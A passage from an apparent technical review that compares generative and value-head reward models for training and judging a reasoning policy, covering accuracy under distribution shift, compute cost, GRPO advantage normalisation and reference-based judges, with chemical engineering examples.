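Shan and colleagues conclude that the generative critic's advantage grows with the shift. The percentages broadly support this, though the last one is slightly lower than the one before it. But the value-head critic's error is lower on AIME and GPQA than on its training distribution, so it doesn't get steadily worse as the material gets less familiar. AIME problems are very hard, and the policy probably fails most of them, so a forecast near zero is a safe guess. In absolute terms, the generative critic reduces error most on MATH500,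 where the shift is mild.

The generative critic was also better at picking the most promising of several continuations. It found the best of eight 33.2% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the value-head critic and 12.5% for a random choice. This test is closer to what a reward model does in best-of-N, and it doesn't depend on how hard the problems are overall.

According to the theory behind the study, a network of fixed depth can do only a limited number of sequential calculations in one pass, while a network that writes down intermediate results can continue for as long as it needs. This predicts that making a value-head critic larger would not help much, and Shan and colleagues found similar errors for such critics from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But value-head reward models do improve with size. The average scores of the four Qwen3 models in Skywork-Reward-V2 rise from 70.9 at 0.6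 billion parameters to 79.3 at 8 billion. So whatever limits critics at this scale doesn't seem to limit reward models in the same way.

Here too, the generative model had extra help. It learned its reasoning style from examples by GPT-5, and its prompt gave the policy's size and average success rate. In a separate test, removing these hints from the prompt raised the error from 0.051 to 0.058. If that test is comparable with the DeepScaleR row, the hints account for about half of the 0.0135 gap between the two critics.

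The claim that generative models generalise better is plausible but weakly supported. They usually keep their lead over value-head models on unfamiliar problems, but there is much less evidence that the lead widens.

### What the comparisons hold equal

Accuracy depends on the base model, the amount of data, the source of the labels and the computation spent on each answer. The studies differ in which of these they control:

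| Comparison | Base model | Amount of data | Labels and guidance | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi k1.5* | Unknown for value head | Equal, about 800,000 | Separate datasets | Unequal |
| Wu and colleagues, fast and slow | Equal | Equal, 20,000 pairs | Same labels, extra GRPO for slow | Unequal |
| Slow mode and Skywork's Qwen3-8B | Equal | 20,000 and 26 million pairs | Different | Unequal |
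| Lee and colleagues | Equal | Same questions and answers | Added rationales from QwQ-32B | Unequal |
| Shan and colleagues | Equal | Tuned for each value-head critic | Added GPT-5 examples and hints | Unequal |

The comparison of fast and slow modes best isolates the effect of reasoning, which is about 3 to 7 points for the 8B model. The choice of base model appears to matter as much, since the two Skywork models differ by 6.5 points. A very large increase in data had a similar effect, a gain of 5.6 points over the fast mode, although that comparison also changes the labels and the judge's format. When a study varies two of these factors at once, it is easy to attribute an effect to the form of the reward model when something else caused it.

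The source of the labels is harder to separate from the model's form, because a generative model needs rationales to train on, and a person or another model has to write them. Reinforcement learning avoids the need for written rationales, as in Wu and colleagues' slow mode, trained by GRPO alone, but it adds training computation. A fair test could give the value head some of the same information, for example by also training its base model to write the rationales.

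None of the studies gives the two forms equal computation. The generative model always uses more, through long reasoning or many votes. The same extra computation could instead be used to run a value head on a larger base model. A fair comparison would therefore test an 8B generative model that writes a thousand tokens against a considerably larger value-head model, which none of these studies does.

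The comparison is also uncertain because the same model's score can differ between papers. An earlier Skywork value-head model scores 64.7 on RM-Bench in the *Skywork-Reward-V2* paper and 72.1 in Wu and colleagues' table. That 7.4-point difference is larger than many of the gaps between the two forms. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that in RewardBench's mathematics questions, the better answer often puts the final result in a box while the worse one uses a different layout, so a reward model can score well by recognising the format.

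The engineering team should probably choose between the two forms based on the kind of error it needs to catch. It could sort a few hundred of the policy's wrong answers into calculation errors, such as a failed unit conversion, and knowledge errors, such as using a correlation outside its range. If most are calculation errors, the evidence favours a generative model. If most are knowledge errors, a value head with broad training may do just as well, and the team should look for a base model that knows more chemical engineering before spending more compute on longer reasoning.

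## Cost, and the kind of score each form gives to training

Suppose one of the chemical engineering problems and its answer come to 1,000 tokens. A value-head reward model processes them in one pass and returns a score. A generative reward model of the same size makes the same pass and then writes, say, eight rationales of 500 tokens each, for a total of 5,000 tokens, or five times as many. This assumes that the software reuses the results of the first pass. If it processes the problem and answer again for each rationale, the total is 12,000.

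The difference in time is larger, because the network processes all 1,000 input tokens at once but generates a rationale one token at a time. It can generate eight rationales in parallel, but each still takes 500 sequential steps.

*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured both time and arithmetic operations on competition mathematics. A 32-billion-parameter policy took 1,434 seconds to write 32 answers on one GPU. The paper's value-head model scored all 32 in 1.66 seconds. Heimdall, a generative reward model, took 3,424 seconds with two rationales per answer, about 2,000 times as long as the value-head model. With one rationale per answer, it used 76 times as many arithmetic operations. However, Heimdall has 32 billion parameters and the value-head model has 1.5 billion, which accounts for a factor of about 21. The remaining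 factor is less than four in operations but about 100 in time.

The extra tokens matter little when an engineer wants the best of 16 answers to one problem, since there are only 64,000 of them. They matter more in reinforcement learning, where the reward model has to score every answer the policy writes. With eight answers to each of the 2,000 problems, one pass through the collection requires 64 million tokens of rationale. If 800 of the 1,000 tokens are the answer, the policy writes only 12.8 million. Generating one rationale per answer reduces the 64 million to 8 million but makes the scores noisier. The team could also skip the rationale in easy cases, as Wu and colleagues' hybrid does.

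### More judging or more answers

A team that wants better answers can spend its computation on judging or on generating more answers for a majority vote. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compare the two with a simple cost formula,

$$C(S,V) = S(1 + \lambda V),$$

where $S$ is the number of answers, $V$ is the number of rationales per answer and $\lambda$ is the length of a rationale divided by the length of an answer. It counts only generated tokens and assumes that one model does both jobs. With 500-token rationales and 800-token answers, $\lambda$ is 0.625, so eight rationales make each answer six times as expensive. Judging 16 answers costs as much as generating 96 and taking a vote.

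In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered MATH problems and a fine-tuned copy judged the answers. Using the judge was more accurate than majority voting for the same number of answers, but less accurate for the same amount of computation when computation was limited. The judge needed 8 times the computation to match majority voting and 128 times to improve on its best result by 3.8%, or about five of the 128 test problems. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, it took 4 times the computation to match majority voting and 16 times to gain 2.5%.

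Majority voting stopped improving at around 128 answers. Extra answers can't help it once the most common answer is clear and wrong, but a judge can still pick a correct answer from the minority. This probably explains why the judge helped most on hard problems, where it solved up to 30% more than majority voting did. Singhi and colleagues also estimated that the best way to use ten times the computation is to generate about 3.7 times as many answers and 2.5 times as many rationales per answer.

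Scoring with a value head costs so little that a team can do it on top of majority voting. Montgomery and colleagues tried this in two ways. The weighted vote, which Zeng and colleagues also used, adds up the scores behind each result. Pessimistic verification takes their average score and subtracts a penalty for rare results,

$$\bar r_a - \alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a + 1},$$

where $n_a$ is the number of answers that reach result $a$, and $\alpha$ was 0.5.

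Suppose 16 attempts at the vessel problem give 2.00 bar nine times with an average score of 0.4, 1.09 bar six times with an average of 0.7, and 0.50 bar once with a score of 0.95. Majority voting picks 2.00 bar and best-of-N picks 0.50 bar. The weighted vote totals are 3.6, 4.2 and 0.95, so that method picks 1.09 bar. Pessimistic verification also picks 1.09 bar, which gets 0.50 while the other two get 0.26 each. The weighted vote needs positive scores, because each extra vote with a negative score would count against its result. A team with Bradley-Terry scores should convert them first, for example with $\sigma$, and check where their zero lies.

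These are the percentages of questions answered correctly with 32 answers per question:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-N, value head | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

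The value head alone scored lower than majority voting on all three mathematics sets. Combining it with the vote added 0.5 to 2.5 points on each set and took about 2% more computation.

Montgomery and colleagues also report that the value head beat Heimdall by 15.3 points on AIME 2025 with a budget of 13.8 minutes. By their timings, that is enough for 16 answers with the value head but only one or two with Heimdall, so the lead comes mostly from having more answers to choose from. The value head kept its advantage for budgets up to 22.5 minutes, after which the generative model could do better.

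Both studies date from 2025, and a better judge would match majority voting with less computation. Singhi and colleagues found that fine-tuning the judge cut the computation it needed by a factor of up to 16. Majority voting also requires final answers that software can match, so it can't help with explanations of why a column floods.

### What GRPO does with Yes and No

The kind of score also matters for training. GRPO computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a generative reward model gives 1 for Yes and 0 for No and accepts six of eight answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each rejected one gets −1.73, the same values as for three right judgements out of four.

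*SPPO* (2026) derives the general rule. If the judge accepts a share $p$ of the answers, the advantages are $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for an accepted answer and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a rejected one. For a group of eight, this gives:

| Answers accepted | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none rejected |

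The policy learns nothing from a problem if the judge accepts or rejects all eight answers. If the team just wants correct results, accepting all eight does no harm beyond the wasted computation, and the team can replace the problem with a harder one. Rejecting all eight is a greater loss, because one of the wrong answers may have come much closer than the others.

Yes/No rewards don't protect the policy from a judge's mistakes. If all eight answers are correct and the judge wrongly rejects the one that uses psi, that answer receives a penalty of −2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight.

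### What GRPO does with value-head scores

A value head almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, so GRPO almost always has a difference to train on, even when the answers are equally good. Suppose eight correct answers score 1.48, 1.49, 1.49, 1.50, 1.50, 1.51, 1.51 and 1.52. Their standard deviation is about 0.012, so the top answer gets an advantage of +1.63 and the bottom one gets −1.63. GRPO therefore trains on them as a clear success and a clear failure, although under the Bradley-Terry model their 0.04 difference in score means only a 51% chance that the top answer is better.

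Multiplying all the differences by 100 would leave the advantages unchanged. The effect is strongest with only two answers per problem. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the division then keeps only the sign of the difference, so the better-scoring answer always gets +1 and the other −1.

Correct answers may receive different scores because of noise or style, such as a shorter explanation or a boxed result. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models a score as $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $f_i$ is the answer's true quality and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. When the true qualities are close together, most of the scores' standard deviation comes from noise, and dividing by it makes the noise as large as real differences in quality would be. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a related lower bound on the error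 in the training update. For a given amount of noise, halving the standard deviation of the rewards quadruples this bound.

The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing, as in a variant called Dr. GRPO. In the example, the largest advantage would then be 0.02, while a group with both right and wrong answers might have advantages around 1. In the 2025 study, removing the division when training with a Bradley-Terry reward model improved both the quality and the variety of the policy's answers. However, problems with widely spread scores then dominate training, whether or not they matter most.

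Another option is to divide by the standard deviation over the whole batch of problems, but the evidence for this is less clear. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation models, the batch-level version trained steadily, but dividing by each group's own standard deviation gave better results on a 2-billion-parameter model.

### Finer scores from a generative model

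A generative reward model can avoid ties by giving more than two scores. The cheapest way is to use the probability of Yes as the reward instead of the verdict itself, since the software has already computed it. Feng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling*, go further and train this probability directly. For each preference pair, they average the probability over four rationales per answer and train the model to make

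$$\frac{p_+}{p_+ + p_-}$$

large, where $p_+$ is the average for the preferred answer and $p_-$ the average for the other. On pairs of mathematical solutions, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model chose correctly 81.6% of the time after this training, compared with 77.2% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

Averaging the verdicts of eight rationales gives nine possible scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of one eighth, but small differences between scores are still stretched. Suppose seven correct answers get eight votes out of eight and the last gets seven, so that only one vote out of 64 is against a correct answer. The advantages are +0.38 for the seven and −2.65 for the last, the same as if all eight votes had gone against the last answer.

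*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* describes the same effect with rewards averaged over up to 40 people. In one run, the policy drifted so far from its starting point that training failed after about 850 steps. A different model trained normally once the researchers also controlled the length of its output, so they treat the failed run as a worst case. A team that averages votes or uses probabilities should still consider leaving out the division, as with a value head.

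Graded scales let the judge give partial credit, so the policy can learn something even when all eight answers are wrong. But the policy may also learn to earn partial credit for its method without getting the result right, which is a form of reward exploitation. Feng and colleagues note that written grades require the model to follow a strict format, which makes its task harder.

For open-ended answers, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, had a judge compare two answers at a time and score each from 0 to 10, with up to one decimal place. Each answer's reward was its average score across all its comparisons. Eight answers make 28 pairs, which take 56 judgements if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Comparing one randomly chosen answer with the other seven, again in both orders, takes only 14.

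They trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts, with the same model acting as its own judge. The table shows win rates on two parts of ArenaHard, a chat benchmark:

| Scoring method | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| One answer at a time | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Pairs with one shared answer | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| All pairs | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| All groups of three | 10.1 | 13.1 |

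The margins of error are about one point for hard prompts and up to two for creative writing. More comparisons clearly helped on hard prompts, while most of the gain in creative writing came without any comparisons. For calculations with a known result, comparisons could do harm, because a judge that compares eight correct answers will still rank some of them above others.

### The same policy with different reward models

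Aggarwal and colleagues also tested how the two forms of reward model affect a policy trained on mathematics. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on problems whose answers are hard for a rule-based checker to match, such as a family of polynomials. They gave none of the reward models a reference answer. Two of the reward models had value heads: Athene-RM-8B, a general model, and AceMath-7B-RM, a specialist in mathematics. A third was a copy of Qwen3-8B with no further training, prompted to reason and then give a score of 0 or 1. A fourth was a 32-billion-parameter generative model trained for judging.

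The main results are averages over five mathematics competitions and a score on physics problems. The middle column is a recalculated average that leaves out HMMT24, one of the competitions:

| Reward model | Five competitions | Without HMMT24 | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 57.7 | 63.3 | 51.7 |
| Athene-RM-8B, value head | 55.0 | 59.3 | 50.4 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, value head | 55.9 | 61.5 | 50.8 |
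| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 61.8 | 64.7 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained judge | 62.3 | 67.1 | 54.2 |

Both value heads made the policy worse, while the prompted model improved it by 4.0 points on average. Nearly three of those points come from HMMT24, where the score rose from 35.4 to 50.0. The average gain on the other four competitions was 1.4 points. Without HMMT24, the reward models keep the same order, with the generative form still first, but its lead is smaller.

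Stretched score differences could have contributed to the value heads' poor results, but the researchers didn't test this. The base models also differ, and Qwen3-8B is newer and reasons at length. In the same experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, the choice of judge mattered more than its form. A prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised the policy's average only from 35.2 to 35.7, less than two of the three value heads did. One of those two, the Llama-based Skywork model, scores very well on reward model benchmarks but raised the average only to 36.0, so its benchmark scores were a poor guide to its usefulness in training.

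Aggarwal and colleagues then asked whose answers a judge should learn from. They trained three versions of a Qwen3-32B judge that differed only in which model had written the answers, and used each to train the 1.7-billion-parameter policy:

| Judge's training answers | Five competitions | Without HMMT24 |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompted only) | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.1 | 44.6 |
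| Qwen3-8B | 40.4 | 44.6 |
| The policy itself | 43.4 | 45.9 |

All three judges became more accurate on held-out answers from the model they had learned from, but only the one trained on the policy's own answers improved the policy more than prompting did. Without HMMT24, its advantage over prompting shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.3, while its lead over the judges trained on other models' answers is more robust, at 1.3 points. The "on-policy" answers came from the policy before its training began, so the experiment doesn't show whether the judge needs updating as the policy changes.

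Training also helped only when the judge was strong enough. It raised the 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy by 10 points but barely changed a 1.7-billion-parameter judge's. It makes sense for the engineering team to sample training answers from the policy it plans to improve, and to check that the trained judge beats a prompted one before using it.

### Which form for which use

| Use | Suggested form | How to use the score |
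|---|---|---|
| Choosing among many answers with a numerical result | Value head | Weighted vote, not the top score alone |
| Choosing among a few answers to a hard problem | Generative | Average over several rationales |
| Rewarding correct results in GRPO | Generative, one rationale | Yes or No, replacing problems where all answers tie |
| Rewarding open-ended answers in GRPO | Generative, comparing pairs | Average over comparisons |
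| GRPO when rationales cost too much | Value head | Subtract the group mean but don't divide |
| Filtering a large collection of answers | Value head trained with cross-entropy | Fixed cutoff, with a generative judge for borderline cases |
| Finding out why an answer is wrong | Generative | Read the rationale and check it |

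## Judging an answer against the ground-truth solution

The chemical engineering team can use its 2,000 worked solutions in four ways. It can show the judge the solution to a problem while the judge scores an answer. It can use the solutions only to label the policy's attempts as correct or incorrect, then train a reward model on the labels. It can turn the solutions into written criteria, such as "converts temperatures to kelvin before using the gas law". Or it can train a judge to tell the worked solutions from the policy's answers, which requires no labels.

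The choice of method depends mainly on which problems the judge will score. When the policy trains on the 2,000 problems, each has a solution, and showing it to the judge is the simplest method and usually the most accurate. A judge that ranks answers to new problems won't have their solutions, so the team must use the existing ones beforehand to make labels, write criteria or train the judge. Labels suit problems with a definite result, while criteria or a judge trained to recognise good solutions are better for questions with no single result to check, such as why a column floods.

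### Comparing instead of solving

A reference-based judge is a reward model with a third input, the ground-truth solution $s$, so its score is

$$R_\theta(p, y, s)$$

instead of $R_\theta(p, y)$. Without $s$, a judge of the vessel problem has to know that the gas law needs absolute temperature. With $s$, it can see that the reference ends in 1.09 bar and the answer in 2.00 bar, and it only has to decide whether the two mean the same thing. This is probably why DeepSeek-GRM judged checkable questions so much better when it received the ground truth.

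Deciding whether two answers mean the same thing can still take some work. Suppose the reference is $a^2-4$ and the policy answers $(a+2)(a-2)$. A string matcher rejects the answer because the characters differ. A judge can multiply out the brackets,

$$(a+2)(a-2) = a^2 - 2a + 2a - 4 = a^2 - 4,$$

and accept it. Computer algebra software can settle this case too, by subtracting one expression from the other and simplifying to zero. But it can't tell that "the pressure rises by nine per cent" is also a correct answer to the vessel problem.

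The judge needs the problem as well as the reference. If the task is to factorise $a^2-4$, an answer of $a^2-4$ equals the reference and is still wrong. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of $1+3.14$ and $1+\pi$, which match or not depending on the question and the marking scheme. Its method collects a judge's recurring errors, writes down the convention behind each one, and adds that convention to the judge's code or prompt only if replaying earlier cases reveals no new mistakes. The engineering team needs such conventions for rounding, for example to decide whether 1.1 bar is close enough to 1.09.

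In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, only 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the questions from many subjects have a single numerical answer that a rule can verify. On answers that are hard to match, Aggarwal and colleagues report that the rule-based checker math-verify agreed with the true labels 5.95% of the time, while OpenAI's o3, acting as a judge, agreed 94.05% of the time. These figures add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the test contained only answers on which the two checkers disagreed. The 5.95% is therefore probably a poor guide to how math-verify does on ordinary answers.

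Both generative and value-head reward models can take a reference solution as input. A developer adds it to the generative model's prompt, and that model may not need further training. For a value head, the developer joins the problem, reference and answer into one text and reads the score from the last hidden state. The value head does need retraining, because a model trained only on problems and answers has not learned to use the reference. *Kimi k1.5* gave references to both kinds of model, and the generative one made a tenth as many errors.

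*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) describes methods that use a reference without a judge, rewarding the policy according to the probability that the language model assigns to the reference answer. One of them, RLPR, uses the model's own token probabilities for the reference answer as the reward, according to *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026). This avoids the need for a second model, but the probability applies only to one particular wording of the answer. A policy whose reasoning leads to 109 kPa may give the equivalent "1.09 bar" a low probability.

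### One judge for many subjects

The judge in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* covers dozens of subjects, and nobody labelled answers for its training. The researchers started with 773,000 school mathematics problems and 638,000 college exam questions, all with reference answers. The exam questions were originally multiple-choice, but the researchers removed the wrong options so that the policy had to write its own answer. Medicine, law, economics, civil engineering and chemistry are among the most common subjects, and the classification scheme also lists chemical engineering.

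The researchers took 20,000 questions from each collection and trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on them by reinforcement learning, with four attempts per question. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged whether the last line of each attempt matched the reference. The researchers saved all 160,000 verdicts and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce them. Because the policy improved during training, the saved attempts vary in quality and include formatting mistakes, which probably makes the new judge more robust.

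The 72-billion-parameter model answered only 22.6% of the exam questions correctly. When it judged answers against references, however, it agreed closely with GPT-4o, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.88 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). So a team can use a model as a judge even if it can't solve most of the problems itself, provided the references are good.

The researchers then trained fresh policies on 30,000 other questions from each collection. These are the percentages of test questions answered correctly, with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that, like GRPO, compares several answers to the same problem:

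| Training | Mathematics | Many subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 15.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the reference answers | 45.7 | 23.1 |
| Rule as reward | 58.5 | 26.3 |
| 72B judge, Yes or No | 61.6 | 28.4 |
| Trained 7B judge, Yes or No | 63.0 | 28.1 |
| Trained 7B judge, probability | 62.9 | 30.0 |

The trained 7B judge does about as well as the model ten times its size that taught it. In a similar run on mathematics, the policy reached 58.8% with an untrained 7B judge and 62.7% with the 72B judge, so training the judge mattered. Using the probability as the reward helped on the exam questions here, but made no difference with one of the other two algorithms the researchers tried.

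The gap between the judge and the rule widened with more data. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, the policy trained with the 7B judge rose from 30.8% to 35.0% on the exam questions, while the one trained with the rule fell from 26.2% to 16.9%. On two other collections of general reasoning questions, the policy trained with the judge scored about ten points higher.

Two things make the judge's lead look larger than it would be for the engineering team. First, the rule accepted an answer only if it contained the reference text, and the mathematics references average 34 to 54 words, so it was bound to reject many correct answers. A checker that converts units and allows for rounding would be a stronger baseline. Second, the 72B model that supplied the judge's training labels also graded the final test. A policy trained on that model's verdicts, or on the judge's imitation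 of them, could have learned what this grader accepts in addition to how to answer the questions.

### How accurate the judges are

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built *VerifyBench* to measure the judges' accuracy directly. They collected problems with reference answers from 41 sources and had 22 language models answer them. At least two people labelled each answer as correct or incorrect. The final set has 1,000 questions, 250 for each of four answer types: numbers, expressions, multiple-choice options and short texts. Each question comes with one correct and one incorrect answer, so a judge that guesses scores 50%.

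A second set, VerifyBench-Hard, has 1,000 answers chosen because strong models disagreed about them. Five models judged about 1.45 million answers, and the researchers drew a sample from those that split the models three to two. People then labelled the sample.

The next table shows the accuracy of several judges, including the 7B judge from *Crossing the Reward Bridge*. The middle column shows how the same model did when the researchers left out the reference:

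| Judge | VerifyBench | No reference | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify (rules) | 66.95 | | 76.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.05 | 64.10 | 43.20 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.10 | 62.10 | 51.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.00 | 75.75 | 70.90 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.80 | 78.90 | 71.80 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 93.80 | 80.15 | 70.60 |
| *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, 7B | 94.00 | | 72.20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.85 | | 87.90 |

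Having the reference solution helps a judge far more than being a bigger model. Qwen3-8B misjudges 6 of every hundred answers with the reference, compared with 20 for Qwen3-235B without it. But the judge must be good enough to use the reference, which made no difference for the smallest model in this comparison, with one billion parameters.

In the hard set, 709 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would score 70.9%. Qwen3-8B gets exactly that score, and math-verify probably scores 76% largely because it rejects answers so readily. Qwen3-32B is at a disadvantage because it is one of the five models whose disagreements defined the set. Even so, gpt-oss-120b is much better than the others at the borderline cases. These judges all date from 2025 or earlier, and they already had little room for improvement on the ordinary set.

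Judges often rejected a correct list of values because its order differed from the reference, or a correct expression because the policy had not simplified it. Qwen3-32B judged 99.4% of single-choice answers correctly but only 87.5% of equations, and GPT-4o judged 78.1% of equations correctly. The team should therefore test its judge on engineering answers that are formulas, such as a rate law, and not just on numbers.

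Yan and colleagues also used five of the checkers as rewards in GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter policy on mathematics. The more accurate checkers generally produced better policies, and some of the weaker ones made the policy worse than it was before training.

### Partial credit, and a test with the wrong reference

A judge with a reference can grade answers on a scale instead of only accepting or rejecting them. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight reasoning model, describes a generative reward model that compares answers with the ground truth and assigns one of five grades. MiniMax used it for science and other factual questions whose answers are objective but can take several valid forms. The company tested the judge on answers labelled by people, concentrating on those that rule-based checkers got wrong. It also had the judge pick the best of N answers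 to each problem and compared its accuracy with the share of problems for which at least one of the N was correct. The gap between the two is the share of problems where the judge picked a wrong answer even though a correct one was available.

*ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur et al., 2026) used graded scores to get a policy started on problems it could not solve. A 4-billion-parameter policy had failed each of the mathematics problems in all 64 attempts. A Yes/No reward gives GRPO no training signal when every attempt in a group fails. Instead, a judge compared each attempt with the full worked solution and gave it a whole-number grade $g$ from 1 to 5, which became the reward $(g-1)/4$. The judge was a copy of the policy, instructed to verify the attempt without solving the problem or filling in missing steps. The policy itself never saw the solution.

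A second version scores the attempt after every step and rewards each step by the change in score. Suppose the attempt at the vessel problem scores 0.5 after "at constant volume, pressure is proportional to temperature", and 0.25 after "the temperature has doubled". The second step then has an advantage of −0.25. Scoring each step against the reference can show where the attempt went wrong, which a single score for the whole answer cannot do.

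After this stage, every policy went through ordinary reinforcement learning with a Yes/No reward. On AIME 2025, the policy trained with graded scores for whole attempts reached 59.1%, compared with 56.0% for one trained only on Yes/No rewards. A policy first fine-tuned on the worked solutions finished at 26.6%, well below the untrained model's 46.5%. This result is a good reason for the engineering team to try its 2,000 solutions in the judge's prompt before using them as examples for the policy to imitate.

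To find out whether the judge really used the reference, Xiang and colleagues kept the policy's attempts fixed and changed what the judge saw. It received the correct solution, no solution, or the solution to a different problem. They counted a grade of 4 or 5 as acceptance, then averaged the share of wrong attempts that the judge accepted and the share of correct attempts that it rejected. A score of 50 means the judge is no better than chance. These are the error rates of the 4-billion-parameter judge:

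| Reference shown | Mathematics | Science, multiple choice | Science, open answers | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17.8 | 14.0 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| None | 39.2 | 37.5 | 25.2 | 8.2 |
| From another problem | 50.4 | 46.0 | 36.7 | 10.0 |

In mathematics and science, giving the judge the correct reference cuts its errors by more than half, and a wrong reference is worse than none. A judge that rejected every attempt would also score 50, so the bottom row may only mean that the judge found no attempts that matched its reference. Judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters showed the same pattern and were not consistently better than the 4-billion-parameter judge. A 0.6-billion-parameter judge stayed close to chance in every condition.

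Programming is the exception, because two correct programs can look completely different. Comparing an answer with the reference solution therefore helps little, and the judge seems to work out for itself what the code does. In a separate experiment with a larger policy, graded scores raised programming performance from 36.5% to 41.9%, but running the code and rewarding the result raised it to 55.0%. For problems the engineering team can simulate, simulation is probably a better way to judge answers than comparison with the worked solution.

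### A value head that reads a reference

Value heads usually take only the problem and the answer as input. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, a value head that also takes a reference and scores the answer relative to it.

POLAR trains in two stages. For the first, the researchers took answers from a large pool of language models. Two of the answers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, come from the same model and a third, $b$, from another. With $a_1$ as the reference, training minimises

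$$-\log \sigma\big(r(p, a_1, a_2) - r(p, a_1, b)\big),$$

which is the Bradley-Terry loss with an unusual kind of pair. It teaches the network to give a higher score to the answer from the same source as the reference. Nobody has to decide which answers are good, so the data is almost unlimited.

The second stage adds human rankings of three answers to a problem. The best answer becomes the reference, and the same loss trains the network to score the second-best above the worst. The engineering team could build such triples without annotators by using the worked solution as the reference, a correct attempt as the better answer and an incorrect attempt as the worse one.

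In a test on science and technology questions, POLAR with 7 billion parameters picked the better of two answers 81.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the best conventional value head. The comparison somewhat favors POLAR because none of the conventional models had learned to use a reference, though each was given one if that improved its score.

The training results are more informative because Dou and colleagues removed the components one at a time. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with different 7-billion-parameter reward models and averaged its scores over 20 benchmarks. The policy scored 56.5 before training. An ordinary value head trained on the human rankings raised the score to 59.7, adding the reference raised it to 60.8, and adding the first training stage raised it to 63.2. The reference alone contributed only about one point, or nearly two with a smaller reward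 model. Fine-tuning the policy directly on the reference answers gave a score of 56.4.

These benchmarks include much chat and instruction-following, where a reference helps less than it does with a numerical result. A more basic concern is that the first stage rewards resemblance, and an answer can resemble a worked solution in layout and tone but still end in the wrong result, 2.00 bar. Before relying on a model like this, the team should compare its scores for a wrong answer in the style of the reference and a correct answer in a different style.

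### Where references fall short

Judging this way requires a reference solution for every problem. The 2,000 problems used to train the policy have one, but a new question from an engineer does not. The judge can instead solve the problem itself and use its own answer as the reference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) finds that this makes a judge better at spotting wrong answers when its own answer is right, but more likely to reject correct answers when its own is wrong. The judge's own answer is therefore least reliable as a reference on the problems where the team most needs help.

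A correct answer may also look different from the reference. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that compared 624 answers with references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. On 26 answers that the reference-based labels marked wrong but people considered correct, judges with only the references gave average scores of about 0.3, while judges with facts retrieved for the question gave 0.65 to 0.78. A match with the reference is therefore strong evidence, much stronger than a mismatch. Wrong rejections are harmful in GRPO, which heavily penalises an answer that is the only one rejected in its group. A sensible precaution is to accept matches immediately and send mismatches to a second judge, with property tables or other relevant facts in its prompt.

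References can also be wrong. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct references in four sets of factual questions with false ones, then counted how often a judge still followed the reference it was given. On science questions, GPT-4o followed the correct reference 98.5% of the time but a random false one only 49.8% of the time. It often rejected answers that matched the false reference exactly. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Detailed instructions and worked examples in the prompt did not solve the problem, but a model trained to reason fell by only 14 points, compared with 49 for its non-reasoning counterpart.

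A judge can make mistakes whether it follows the reference solution or relies on its own knowledge. Suppose a worked solution has a misprint, 1.90 bar instead of 1.09. A judge that follows the reference will reward the policy for 1.90 and penalize it for the right answer. A judge that relies on its own knowledge may catch the misprint, but it may also overrule a correct reference that uses unusual property data. The team probably wants to use a judge that follows the references, and to check them before training starts. It can have a strong model solve each problem several times, then ask an engineer to review the problems where most attempts agree on a result that differs from the worked solution.

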